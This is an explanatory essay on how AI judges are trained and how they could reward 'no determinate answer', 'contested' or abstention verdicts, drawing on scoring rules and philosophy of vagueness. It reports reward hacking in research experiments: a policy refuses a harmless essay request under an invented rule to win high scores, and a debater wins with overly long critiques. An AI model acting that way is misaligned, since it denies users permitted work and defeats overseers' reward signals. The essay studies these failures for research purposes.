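# Rewarding "no determinate answer" and abstention verdicts when training AI judges

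## How AI judges are trained and what verdicts they may give

An AI judge is a language model that assesses text written by another model or a person. It reads an answer, a pair of answers or the transcript of a debate, then returns a verdict, such as whether an answer is correct, which of two is better, or a score. Developers use judges to compare finished models and also to train new ones, because a verdict that can be converted into a number can serve as a reward. Usually the judge has to pick a side or give a number on every question. But some questions have no correct answer, and on others well-informed people disagree even about whether there is one. Developers could let a judge call such a question indeterminate (nothing settles the answer) or contested (informed people reasonably give different answers), or let it abstain, which means giving no verdict. It is difficult to reward these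 responses when they are right without teaching the judge to give them whenever a question is hard.

### How a verdict changes a model

A program can check a sum against an answer key or run code against tests, but it has no comparable way to grade an essay or a piece of advice. Human graders are too slow for many of the tasks that programs can't check. Brown-Cohen and Kenton of Google DeepMind point out in their blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Developers therefore use AI judges instead.

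In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. The policy writes an answer, a grader gives it a numerical score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that answers with high rewards become more likely and those with low rewards less likely. The cycle repeats, often for hundreds of steps. When the grader is an AI judge, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

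There are two main kinds of AI judge. A reward model reads an answer and outputs only a number. It typically learns to do this from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. The other kind is a general language model that is given written instructions and may reason at length before giving a verdict. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses one name for both kinds, and "judge" covers both here too.

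In their experiments, the policy writes eight answers to each instruction, and the judge scores each from 0 to 9. An algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) then subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the "advantage", sets how strongly the update pushes the policy towards or away from that answer. For example, in a group of four answers with scores of 7, 5, 5 and 3, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the best answer gets an advantage of +1.41, the worst gets −1.41, and the two in the middle get zero. Because only differences within the group count, the policy learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same score, whether that score is 9 or 0.

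Many training schemes penalize the policy for drifting from the model it started as. They measure the drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer the policy now gives, this takes the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, then averages the results. An unchanged policy has a divergence of zero. A KL penalty multiplies the divergence by a chosen weight and subtracts it from what the policy is trained to maximize, so a new habit has to earn enough reward to outweigh the penalty. The penalty does not always help. Liu and colleagues left it out of their main runs because it brought no improvement, and when they tried weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with a judge that scored answers without reasoning first, the policy learned to exploit that judge at every weight.

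In reward hacking, a policy learns to exploit the judge's systematic mistakes for reward. One case from the same experiments is directly relevant to abstention. A small policy learned that it could score very well by refusing, and refusal became its standard way of answering. It would claim that the request broke the platform's rules, make up a rule to fit, and append a note praising the refusal. When it refused a harmless request for a 350-word essay on habits in this way, the much larger model that Liu and colleagues used as their gold standard gave the refusal a 9. On the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, the same policy won about 90 per cent of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a far stronger model.

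Debate is one attempt to make judges harder to fool. A debater is a model that argues before a judge and earns reward for convincing it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in the paper behind the DeepMind post, gave one policy two roles: "Alice" solves a mathematics problem and "Bob" criticizes the solution. A weaker judge, which the researchers never updated, then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. Without Bob, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without him, and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the answer key reached 77.3 per cent. The gain in peak accuracy from adding Bob is small, and it came only after the researchers capped the length of his critiques. In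 early runs, Bob wrote long critiques and won almost every debate.

### Calibration and scoring rules

Some judges report a probability that an answer is correct. Such a judge is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the answers are correct, so that about 70 per cent of the answers it rates at 0.7 are correct. Calibration alone does not make a judge useful. If half the answers in a set are correct, a judge that reports 0.5 for every answer is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish the correct answers from the incorrect ones.

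Developers can train a judge towards informative and honest probabilities with a proper scoring rule, a reward whose expected value is highest when the judge reports its true probability. The two best-known rules are the Brier score and the logarithmic score.

The Brier score penalizes a judge by the squared gap between the probability it reports and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. A judge that reports 0.8 receives a penalty of (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the answer is correct and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it is wrong. If the judge's evidence supports 0.8, its expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Reporting 1 instead would raise the expected penalty to 0.20, and reporting 0.5 would raise it to 0.25. In general, if the true probability is q and the judge reports p, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest only when p equals q.

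The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to the actual outcome. If the judge reports a 0.8 probability that an answer is correct, it scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 when the answer is correct and ln 0.2 = −1.61 when it is wrong. A judge whose true probability is 0.8 would average −0.50 with this report, compared with −0.69 for reporting 0.5 and −0.93 for reporting 0.99. The penalty for misplaced certainty is unlimited, since a report of 1 on a wrong answer scores minus infinity.

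Liu and colleagues trained their reasoning judges with a reward similar to the Brier score. The gold-standard model had already scored each answer from 0 to 9. The reward was calculated by squaring the difference between the judge's score and the gold-standard score, dividing by 81 (the largest possible squared difference), and subtracting the result from 1. A judge that missed by two points received about 0.95.

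All of these formulas require an outcome. The Brier score, for example, requires a 1 or a 0, and neither is right for a question without a correct answer. If graders assign arbitrary labels, half of them 1 and half 0, the judge's best report is 0.5, which is also its best report on a coin toss and on a solvable problem where it has no evidence either way.

### What the usual formats cannot express

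The judge used by Kenton and colleagues must end its verdict by naming a winner, Alice if her final answer is correct and Bob if it is not. Alice's instructions say "All questions are solvable", and she receives a negative reward if she gives no final answer in the required form. These rules do no harm in their experiments, because every problem came with a reference answer. But Kenton and colleagues also list "subjective value judgments and tradeoffs" among the tasks for which debate is most needed, and many of those questions may not be solvable. Averaging the judge's votes does not distinguish a hard problem from one with no solution, since a four-to-four split gives each debater 0.5 in either case.

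Comparisons between two answers can be just as strict. In their pairwise set-up, Liu and colleagues require the judge to reply only with "Output (a)" or "Output (b)", and add, "Do NOT say both / neither are good."

Even a numerical scale has no point that means "this question cannot be scored". During training, the judge of Liu and colleagues receives −1 for any output that is not a whole number from 0 to 9, while the worst possible valid guess, wrong by nine points, receives 0. The judge therefore does better to make up a score than to object to the question. When Liu and colleagues train a policy, they use the average of the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each, as the reward. This hides the judge's uncertainty, because a judge that gives equal probability to 2 and 8 produces the same reward, 5, as a judge that is certain of a 5.

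Some formats offer a tie. The instructions for the Arena-Hard benchmark, which Liu and colleagues reprint, allow five verdicts, with a tie in the middle. But a tie only compares the two answers and doesn't show whether the question has a determinate answer. A judge can give a tie to two equally wrong solutions to a solvable equation, or to two equally good essays on a question that nobody can settle.

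Judges may also leave such an option unused. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel et al., 2025) tested five models on questions that people disagree about, from moral dilemmas to matters of taste. The models could call a matter debatable when answering a question directly, and could declare a tie when judging two opposing answers. All five took sides more often as judges than as answerers. In a preliminary test, GPT-4o seldom took a neutral position unless the prompt offered one. These models are now old, and the size of the effect may well differ in current judges, but the results show that a model's balanced manner in conversation is poor evidence of how it will behave as a judge.

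### Five example questions

Five questions, each awkward for a judge in its own way, will serve as running examples.

The Riemann hypothesis, conjectured in 1859, concerns the zeros of a certain function and, through them, the distribution of the prime numbers. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) recounts how Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof with the company's AI model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified on 21 November 2026 that the statement and the proof are correct, after several independent checking programs had accepted the proof. Since the hypothesis had been true all along, a judge asked about it in October 2026 would have been right to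 answer "nobody knows" but wrong to answer "indeterminate", although no one could have shown the error at the time.

The continuum hypothesis holds that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed between them that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, can neither prove nor refute it. A judge therefore cannot settle the question from those axioms, and mathematicians and philosophers disagree about whether any further fact would make a verdict correct.

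A judge asked whether a man of 178 centimetres is tall has all the relevant measurements. More precise ones would not settle the question, because the word "tall" has no sharp boundary.

The question "Someone eats three slices of a pizza. How many remain?" does not give the total. If a policy assumes eight slices without saying so and answers "five", it will look competent to a judge that makes the same assumption. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025), which tests whether models decline questions they cannot properly answer, accepts a request for clarification in such a case and counts a single answer without a caveat as a failure to abstain.

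Finally, whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends depends a lot on the person, and there are decent reasons on both sides. A judge that has to choose may fall back on whichever consideration it weighs most. For example, on another question of taste, the judges that Radharapu and colleagues tested favoured watching sport on television because it is convenient.

Most of these cases could be grouped under one label, and *AbstentionBench* does something similar. According to *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), it covers six reasons for abstaining, including a missing premise, an answer that nobody yet knows and a subjective question, but sorts its problems into only two classes, answerable and unanswerable. That is enough to test whether a model will decline at all, but a judge that learned only from those two labels would have no reason to treat the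 Riemann hypothesis, before it was proved, differently from the question about friends.

### Two opposite errors

A judge that must always choose will sooner or later reward "yes, he is tall" over "no, he is not" for a man of borderline height, or "five slices" over "it depends on the total" when the total isn't given. GRPO uses only the judge's score, so an arbitrary preference changes the policy just as a sound verdict on a theorem does. Over many such verdicts, the policy learns to sound certain without grounds and picks up any biases the judge has.

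Allowing a judge to answer "indeterminate" invites the opposite error, a false indeterminacy claim, in which the judge gives that verdict on a question that has an answer. Such a claim takes little effort, sounds thoughtful and is hard to refute while the answer is unknown, as it was for the Riemann hypothesis until November 2026. If the verdict also earns a safe reward, training will reinforce it, much as it reinforced the invented rule in the policy of Liu and colleagues. *AbstentionBench* includes answerable questions alongside the unanswerable ones so that a model cannot score well by declining everything.

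## What "no determinate answer" means and how it differs from not knowing

Whether a judge is wrong to answer "indeterminate" depends on what the word means. In everyday speech it can refer to ignorance, vagueness, missing information or disagreement, and a judge should respond to each differently.

### Definitions

A question is *determinate* if it has a correct answer, whether or not anyone knows it. A determinate question is *unknown* to a judge if the judge does not know the answer. An unknown question can become known without its answer changing. For example, nobody knew in October 2026 whether the Riemann hypothesis was true, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof that November.

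A question is *indeterminate* if its meaning and the facts together do not make any answer correct. Research cannot help, since no relevant fact is missing. For example, people could agree to count everyone who is at least 180 centimetres in height as tall, but they would then be answering a new question.

A question is *underspecified* if the person asking has left out something the answer depends on. One more sentence from that person may make the question determinate.

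A question is *contested* if informed people reasonably give different answers. This describes the people and their reasons, so it leaves open whether one of them is right.

*Abstention* is something a judge does, whereas the other terms describe questions. A judge that answers "indeterminate" or "contested" makes a claim about the question, which may be false. An abstention may be lazy or unhelpful, but it can't be false because it makes no claim about the question.

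| Question | Status | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the Riemann hypothesis true? (asked in October 2026) | Determinate, unknown | A proof or a counterexample |
| How many slices of pizza remain? | Underspecified | The number of slices at the start |
| Is a man of 178 centimetres tall? | Indeterminate, on most views | Nothing, unless "tall" changes its meaning |
| Is a large social circle better than a few close friends? | Contested | Perhaps nothing |
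| Is the continuum hypothesis true? | Contested, and so is whether it has an answer | Perhaps new axioms, perhaps nothing |

Some questions belong in more than one row. "Tall" is partly underspecified, because a tall jockey may be a short basketball player. The philosopher Hartry Field makes the same point about "rich" in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* (2000). A context settles many cases, but any realistic context leaves others open. The question about friends may be both underspecified (better for whom?) and indeterminate. Field finds it tempting to say that no objective fact makes chocolate ice cream better than coffee.

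Permanent ignorance is different from indeterminacy. Field's example is the interior of a black hole. If the universe is not deterministic, it may be impossible for anyone outside to find out some details of the interior, but there are still facts about them. Lorentz and Einstein agreed that nobody could verify whether two distant events were absolutely simultaneous, but disagreed about whether there was a fact to verify.

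Indeterminacy can also go unnoticed. Before Newton, nobody distinguished an object's mass from its weight. People compared things on the Earth's surface, where the two go together, so nothing in their use of "heavier than" determined which one it meant. Field concludes that if an object on the Moon has more mass but less weight than an object on Earth, no fact settles whether it is "heavier" in the old sense. No judge of that period could have known this, and a judge today may likewise be confident about a question whose indeterminacy nobody has discovered.

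### The continuum hypothesis

The continuum hypothesis is the hardest of the five examples to classify. The standard axioms don't settle it. Field notes that they are consistent with the real numbers being one size above the whole numbers, as the hypothesis requires, or 817 sizes above, or nearly any other larger size.

This independence does not by itself make the question indeterminate, because the axioms may describe the sets incompletely. According to the universe view in set theory, there is a single universe of sets in which every question about sets has a definite answer, so the answer to the hypothesis is merely unknown. According to the multiverse view, there are many concepts of set, each with its own universe. *Formalism 25* (2025) contrasts Erhardt, who is sympathetic to the idea that the hypothesis has an undiscovered truth value, with the set theorist Joel David Hamkins, who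 thinks it need not have one.

Those who expect an answer can point to partial results, several of which appear in *Gödel's Program in Set Theory* (2024). A counterexample to the hypothesis would be a set of real numbers of intermediate size. Georg Cantor proved that no closed set (one that contains all its limit points) has such a size, and the same is true of analytic sets, a broader class. Large cardinal axioms, which assert that extremely large infinite sets exist, rule out counterexamples in still wider classes. But the hypothesis covers every set of real numbers, including those no one can define. Field wrote in 2000 that no known extension of the axioms, except ad hoc ones, fixed the number of reals.

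Proposed new axioms also conflict with each other. Hamkins, in *How the continuum hypothesis could have been a fundamental axiom* (2024), argues that mathematicians could easily have come to treat the hypothesis as a basic principle. Others defend axioms under which it is false, and the set of real numbers is two sizes larger than the set of whole numbers, or vastly larger than that. Hamkins's argument makes the choice of axioms look like a historical accident, but he accepts that someone who believes in a single universe of sets would instead take it as an argument that the hypothesis is true.

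Other philosophers of mathematics go further. In the formal theory of *Internal Categoricity and the Generic Multiverse* (2025), the hypothesis is true in some worlds and false in others. From the standpoint of the background universe behind all the worlds, every set is countable, so nobody can state the hypothesis. Either way, it has no definitive answer in that theory. *Logical Dependence of Physical Determinism on Set-theoretic Metatheory* (2025) sketches but does not fully defend the position that the dispute over whether there is one universe or many has no content until someone picks a background framework, and that picking one is a practical matter.

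These doubts have much less force in arithmetic. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement about whole numbers, and someone who doubts that the continuum hypothesis has an answer can still accept that such statements have one. According to *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism* (2026), Peter Koellner leaves open that incompatible theories may be equally legitimate at the level of the continuum hypothesis, but not for ordinary arithmetic. The paper questions whether even arithmetic is so clear, since mathematicians may need large cardinals to settle some arithmetical statements.

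A judge that calls the continuum hypothesis "indeterminate" or "unknown" therefore takes a side in a live dispute over whether it has an answer, while "contested" is accurate whichever side is right. The difference matters for research because, as Field points out, a set theorist who thinks there is an answer may try to collect evidence for it, while one who thinks there is none will find talk of evidence misguided and consider each possibility worth developing.

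### What probability to give an indeterminate claim

Suppose a judge has measured the man, knows how people use the word "tall", and is certain that "he is tall" is indeterminate. It still has to report a probability. Philosophers call a degree of belief between 0 and 1 a *credence*, and they disagree about which credence is right here.

On Field's account, a judge's credence in a claim is the probability it gives to the claim being determinately true. If the judge is certain that a man is a borderline case of "tall", its credence in "he is tall" is therefore zero, and so is its credence in "he is not tall". Suppose instead that the judge has not measured the man, and gives a probability of 0.3 to his being determinately tall, 0.5 to his being determinately not tall, and 0.2 to his being a borderline case. Its credences in "he is tall" and "he is not tall" are then 0.3 and 0.5, which add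 up to 0.8. The missing 0.2 is the probability it gives to the matter being indeterminate. For a coin that has landed out of sight, the credences in heads and tails still add up to 1, because the judge is certain that one of them is determinately true.

The same information can be written as an interval from the credence in the claim (0.3) to 1 minus the credence in its negation (0.5). When the judge is sure that the claim is indeterminate, the interval runs from 0 to 1.

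Field's reason is that speculating about a question with no answer is misguided, and a judge that splits its belief between "tall" and "not tall" is still speculating. The result looks odd because the judge is certain that the man is either tall or not tall, yet gives no credence to "tall" or to "not tall". In 2000 Field accepted this to keep classical logic. In *No fact of the matter* (2003), he argued instead for rejecting the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement of the form "A or not A" is true.

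According to the degree view, the right credence for a central borderline case is 0.5. Williams (2010), in *Degree supervaluational logic*, works this out using *sharpenings*, ways of making a vague word exact without contradicting its clear cases. Suppose the admissible cut-offs for "tall" are the ten whole centimetres from 174 to 183. A man of 178 centimetres counts as tall under five of the ten, so the credence that he is tall should be 0.5. For a man of 181 centimetres it should be 0.8. The credence rises smoothly with height, as many people feel it should, and "he is tall and not tall" gets zero because no cut-off makes it true. The drawback for a judge is that 0.5 is also the right credence that a hidden coin landed heads, so the same number is used for borderline cases and unknown facts.

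Stephen Schiffer tries to distinguish indeterminacy from ignorance by separating two kinds of partial belief. Standard partial belief expresses uncertainty, while "vagueness-related" partial belief expresses ambivalence, the feeling of being pulled both ways when there is no hidden fact. MacFarlane's *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe* illustrates the difference with two coins. If both are fair and about to be tossed, the credence that the first lands heads and the second tails is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If instead the first coin is borderline shiny and the second borderline old, someone might half-believe each claim. It seems reasonable for them also to half-believe that the first is shiny and the second old, so 0.25 looks too low. Schiffer's rule for such cases takes the lower of the two degrees of belief instead of multiplying them.

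That rule also has problems. Suppose Tek is taller than Tim, both are borderline tall, and the vagueness-related belief is 0.5 that Tek is tall and 0.4 that Tim is. The belief that Tek is not tall is then also 0.5. Taking the lower degree gives 0.4 to both "both are tall" and "Tim is tall and Tek is not", although the second would mean that only the shorter man is tall. MacFarlane also finds a case in which Schiffer's four degrees of belief (two kinds, for a claim and for its negation) add up to 0.97, although Schiffer's own law requires them to add up to 1. MacFarlane still finds the basic idea of two dimensions compelling, but thinks it needs better rules.

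Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, replaces the single credence with a set of credences, one for each sharpening. For the man of 178 centimetres, five of the cut-offs above give 1 and five give 0, so the judge's set contains only 0 and 1. If the judge has to act, it may take any action that is best under at least one sharpening. Williams suggests that it choose at random, in proportion to the number of sharpenings that favour each action. If it had to answer "tall" or "not tall", it would say "tall" half the time.

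Choices made this way must constrain later ones. Williams imagines a selfish man, Alpha, who is about to go through a machine that leaves it indeterminate whether the person who comes out, Omega, is still him. Alpha can pay 100 dollars now so that Omega receives thousands later. That is a good deal if Alpha is Omega and a waste if he is not, so both choices are permissible. Suppose Alpha pays, and a broker then offers him half his money back if he cancels the contract. If Alpha is not Omega, he should accept. But if he pays and then cancels, he has lost 50 dollars for nothing, whoever Omega is. Williams's solution is to discard the sharpenings that would not have recommended the earlier choice and use only the remaining ones. By the same rule, a judge that has arbitrarily classed a 178-centimetre man as tall must also class a 179-centimetre man as tall.

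One of Williams's examples shows that 0.5 can be right for an indeterminate claim for an ordinary reason. Suppose it is indeterminate whether "hails" means "heads" or "tails", and a fair coin is about to be tossed. "It will land hails" is indeterminate, but its probability is 0.5 on either reading.

### A proof that the credence must be zero

Santorio and Williams (2022) show in *Indeterminacy and Triviality* that Field's zero is surprisingly hard to avoid, even though many people struggle to accept it. They start from a principle they call Certainty: anyone certain of a claim should also be certain that it is determinate. The motivation is that someone certain that Frida is tall should bet on it at any odds, and it would be strange to do so while suspecting that no fact settles whether she is tall.

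The proof needs three more assumptions:

- *Identity:* the credence in A, given A, is 1.
- *Bound:* if learning A would make someone certain of B, their present credence in B is at least as high as their present credence in A.
- *Closure:* if someone rational gives A any credence above zero and then learns A, their new credences are rational too.

Now take a rational judge with some credence above zero that the man is tall.

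1. Suppose it learns that he is tall. By Identity, its credence in "he is tall" becomes 1.
2. By Closure its new state is rational, so Certainty applies, and its credence in "he is determinately tall" becomes 1 as well.
3. Learning "he is tall" would therefore make it certain of "he is determinately tall". By Bound, its present credence in "he is determinately tall" must be at least as high as its present credence in "he is tall".
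4. If the judge is certain that the matter is indeterminate, its credence in "he is determinately tall" is zero. Its credence in "he is tall" can be no higher, so it is zero too.

The same steps give zero for "he is not tall". A judge that reports 0.5 while being sure that it is indeterminate whether he is tall therefore violates at least one of the four principles.

Santorio and Williams do not recommend accepting the conclusion everywhere. Some philosophers hold that claims about the future are indeterminate, and on that view the proof implies that a traveller should reject outright the claim "I will catch the train this afternoon". But the ways to avoid the conclusion also have drawbacks. Denying Closure means insisting that people can learn only perfectly determinate things, although much of what they learn by looking or being told seems vague. Giving up Bound means changing the usual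 definition of conditional probability. Weakening Certainty does not help much, because if certainty of a claim requires only near-certainty that it is determinate, the credence in an indeterminate claim still has to be close to zero.

Field's interval does not clearly escape either. If an interval from 0 to 1 expresses the lowest possible confidence, it is another way of writing his zero. People more commonly read such an interval as complete agnosticism. Santorio and Williams note that on this reading Field would no longer give the lowest confidence to indeterminate claims, and their proof would count against him.

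A developer who labels indeterminate questions 0.5 when training a judge commits to a disputed theory, just as they would by labeling them 0.

### Why one number is not enough

Another approach is to leave the indeterminate cases out of the calculation. Égré, Rossi and Sprenger (2022), in *Certain and Uncertain Inference with Indicative Conditionals*, do this for statements such as "if it rains, the match will be cancelled". The statement is true if it rains and the organizers cancel, false if it rains and the teams play, and neither if the day stays dry. The *trivalent probability* of a statement A is

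p(A) = weight of the cases where A is true ÷ (weight of the cases where A is true + weight of the cases where A is false).

The formula leaves out indeterminate cases, much as a bookmaker calls off a bet on what will happen if it rains when the day stays dry. For the unmeasured man, weights of 0.3 for tall, 0.5 for not tall and 0.2 for borderline give 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375. Weights of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.92 also give 0.375, so the result doesn't show how much weight is on the indeterminate cases. If all the weight is on them, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and Égré and colleagues set the probability to 1 by convention. The negation also gets 1, because it is indeterminate in the same cases.

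The rival theories differ on whether a claim that is certainly indeterminate should get a credence of 0, 0.5, 1 or no single number. A general argument with four premises shows that no single number can work for a judge.

1. A judge can be sure that a question has an answer and have evenly balanced evidence about it. It can also be sure that a question has no answer.
2. Whoever uses the verdict should respond differently in the two cases.
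3. If the user has only the judge's report to go on, this is possible only when the two reports differ.
4. If the report is a single probability, determinate questions already use the whole scale. For every number from 0 to 1 there could be a determinate question on which the evidence supports exactly that number.

So whatever number the judge reports for an indeterminate question would be the correct report for some determinate question. For example, 0.5 is correct for a fair coin flip whose result is hidden, 0 for a claim known to be false, and 1 for a claim known to be true.

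The examples readily support the second premise. More computation might help with a hard theorem, but no amount will settle whether the man is tall. The answer "it depends on what you mean by tall" should earn a policy credit, but the same kind of answer about a sum should not. The third premise describes training fairly well, since an algorithm such as GRPO receives only the judge's score. A person who reads the question may see at once that it is vague, but they are then doing part of the judge's work.

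In response to the fourth premise, a developer could reserve one number, say exactly 0.5, to mean "indeterminate". The judge could then no longer report 0.5 for a hidden coin, and would have to report a number slightly above or below its honest probability. The reserved number would be a third verdict, but a proper scoring rule would still score it as a probability.

### If every borderline case has a hidden answer

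Epistemicists, the best known of whom is Timothy Williamson, deny the first premise for vague questions. They hold that "tall" has an exact cut-off that nobody can discover, so a man of 178 centimetres is either tall or not, and calling the question indeterminate is always a mistake. Field illustrates Williamson's argument with Joe, who is moderately rich. Joe is either rich or not. If he is rich, that is a fact, and if he is not, that is a fact too, so there is a fact about whether Joe is rich.

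The argument is hard to fault, and it would apply to any question, including the one about ice cream. One can resist it by refusing to assert that Joe is either rich or not rich, or by denying that "Joe is rich" implies "it is a determinate fact that Joe is rich". Field chose the second option in 2000. His main objection to epistemicism is that it treats whether Joe is rich as a fact beyond our reach, like the interior of a black hole, which he finds unbelievable.

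MacFarlane's discussion of Schiffer suggests another difficulty. If borderline claims were merely uncertain, credences in independent ones should multiply. Someone who half-believes that Harry is bald, that he is thin and that he is nice should then have a credence of only 0.125 that he is all three, yet many people would half-believe that he is all three. An epistemicist can reply that people are bad at probability, so the example is only suggestive.

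Even if epistemicism is true, a judge still needs to separate questions that more work might settle from those that no work could. The label would have to change from "indeterminate" to "unknowable", but a single probability would convey unknowability no better than it conveys indeterminacy. Underspecified questions are unaffected, since the pizza question would still omit the number of slices.

### Whether a second number would do

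One number is not enough, but for a simple yes-or-no question, a judge can give a second number instead of a third verdict. The three weights for the unmeasured man add up to 1, so any two of them determine the third. Field's pair of credences, 0.3 and 0.5, therefore gives all three. So does a probability of 0.8 that the question is determinate, together with a trivalent probability of 0.375 that the man is tall if it is, because 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3. Scoring two such numbers takes more care than scoring one, but they let a judge distinguish a hidden coin from a borderline case.

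Reporting two numbers works only if everyone agrees on what the second one measures. An interval from 0.3 to 0.5 may mean that the judge assigns a probability of 0.2 to there being no determinate answer, or that the judge is certain there is one but can't narrow the probability any further. Field argues that these two states obey different laws across many related claims, but a single reported interval isn't enough to tell which laws apply.

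Two numbers also cannot express "contested". Someone may be certain that a question has an answer, give one answer a probability of 0.7, and still recognize that informed people reasonably disagree. Nor can two numbers express abstention, because any pair of numbers makes a claim about the question.

### When indeterminacy is itself indeterminate

"Borderline" is a vague word too. If 178 centimetres is borderline and 195 is clearly tall, at some heights in between it is unclear whether a man is borderline or tall. Philosophers call this *higher-order indeterminacy*. In Field's account, a man may be definitely borderline, somewhere between borderline and tall, or somewhere between borderline and not tall. He may also be what Field calls "hopelessly indeterminate", which means that he is not definitely tall, not definitely not tall, and not definitely borderline. Field thinks that many situations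 fit this last description.

In the hopeless case, calculating indeterminacy from a judge's credences gives the opposite result from asking the judge directly. Suppose the judge is certain that a man falls into this case. Its credence is zero in both "he is tall" and "he is not tall". Field measures indeterminacy by how far the sum of these credences falls short of 1, so a developer who calculates it would record total indeterminacy. But the judge's credence in "it is indeterminate whether he is tall" is also zero, since that claim is not definitely true, so a developer who asks the judge directly would record none.

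Adding a verdict for "indeterminate whether indeterminate" would not solve the problem, because that verdict would have borderline cases too. But a boundary can be vague and still have clear cases on both sides. Santorio and Williams also note that higher-order indeterminacy is natural for words like "tall" but seems out of place in other areas, such as claims about the future. Higher-order indeterminacy does rule out a perfect answer key, because for some questions near the boundary, nothing will settle whether "indeterminate" was the right verdict. A developer who labels that verdict correct or incorrect is making the same sort of arbitrary choice as a judge that calls the man tall.

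## How to score a third verdict

A developer who lets a judge give a third verdict has to decide what reward to give for each verdict. Abstention is easier to score because it requires only an ordinary answer key. Scoring "indeterminate" also requires a record of which questions have determinate answers.

### When abstaining pays

Suppose a judge earns 1 for a right verdict, loses L for a wrong one and gets 0 for abstaining. If its best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing is worth on average

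p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L.

If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −L and abstaining scores 0, a judge with probability p of being right scores p − L(1 − p) on average by answering. This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L), which is the abstention threshold. The threshold is 0.5 when L = 1 and 0.75 when L = 3. A judge that is 60 per cent sure therefore gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average by answering when L = 1. When L = 3, answering scores 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 on average, so the judge should abstain. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, and any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining.

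A judge that chooses between two verdicts has no reason to abstain unless the penalty L is above 1. Either "correct" or "incorrect" must have a probability of at least 0.5, so at L = 1 the expected score of the more likely one is never below zero. At L = 3 the judge should abstain whenever its probability that the answer is correct lies between 0.25 and 0.75. On an open question, such as the name of a minor official, a model's best guess may have only a 10 per cent chance of being right. A judge may therefore almost never abstain under a penalty that makes a question-answering model abstain often.

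### From Chow's reject option to language models

The threshold comes from research on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) treated recognition as a statistical decision. The designer assigns a loss to each outcome in advance, and the machine minimizes the expected loss. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for rejecting a character and how the error rate and the rejection rate depend on each other.

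*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) states Chow's rule in terms of penalties: 0 for a right classification, 1 for a wrong one, and c for a rejection. The machine should reject whenever its most probable class has a probability of 1 − c or less. This threshold is equivalent to the one in the reward version. There, abstaining earns 1 less than a right verdict and a wrong verdict earns 1 + L less, so the penalty for abstaining is 1/(1 + L) of the penalty for an error. Substituting that fraction for c gives 1 − c = L/(1 + L).

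A judge that follows Chow's rule has to know which side of the threshold its probability is on, but not the exact value. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that if c is 0.2, the machine should answer whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of remote-sensing images, shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

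Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, apply the same reasoning to tests of language models. Most of the popular benchmarks they reviewed give an abstention the same zero as a wrong answer, which makes guessing the best strategy. They propose penalizing errors and stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. They also show that a penalty of L has the same effect on choices as giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and L/(1 + L) for abstaining. (Their earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), prints a penalty of 2 beside the threshold 0.75. The formula gives 3, which is the figure in the later version.)

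Kalai and colleagues tested four question-answering models from late 2025 on 4,326 factual questions, without training them, using stated thresholds equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative average scores, so each would have scored higher by always abstaining.

They also tried a simple precaution, in which a model writes two answers and abstains if they disagree. With no stated penalty, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55. A developer who picks models by accuracy alone would have rejected the precaution.

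### Training with a reward for abstaining

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the rule with L = 1 as a training reward, so a right answer earned 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. It compared this with a two-valued reward that gave −1 to both abstentions and wrong answers. The policies it trained answered factual questions and did not act as judges.

They explain the difference with a GRPO group that contains one abstention and one wrong answer. Under the two-valued reward both get −1, so neither has an advantage and the policy learns nothing from the group. Under the three-valued reward the abstention gets 0 and the wrong answer gets −1. The mean is then −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.5, so the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer −1. If the group also contains a right answer, that answer gets the highest reward.

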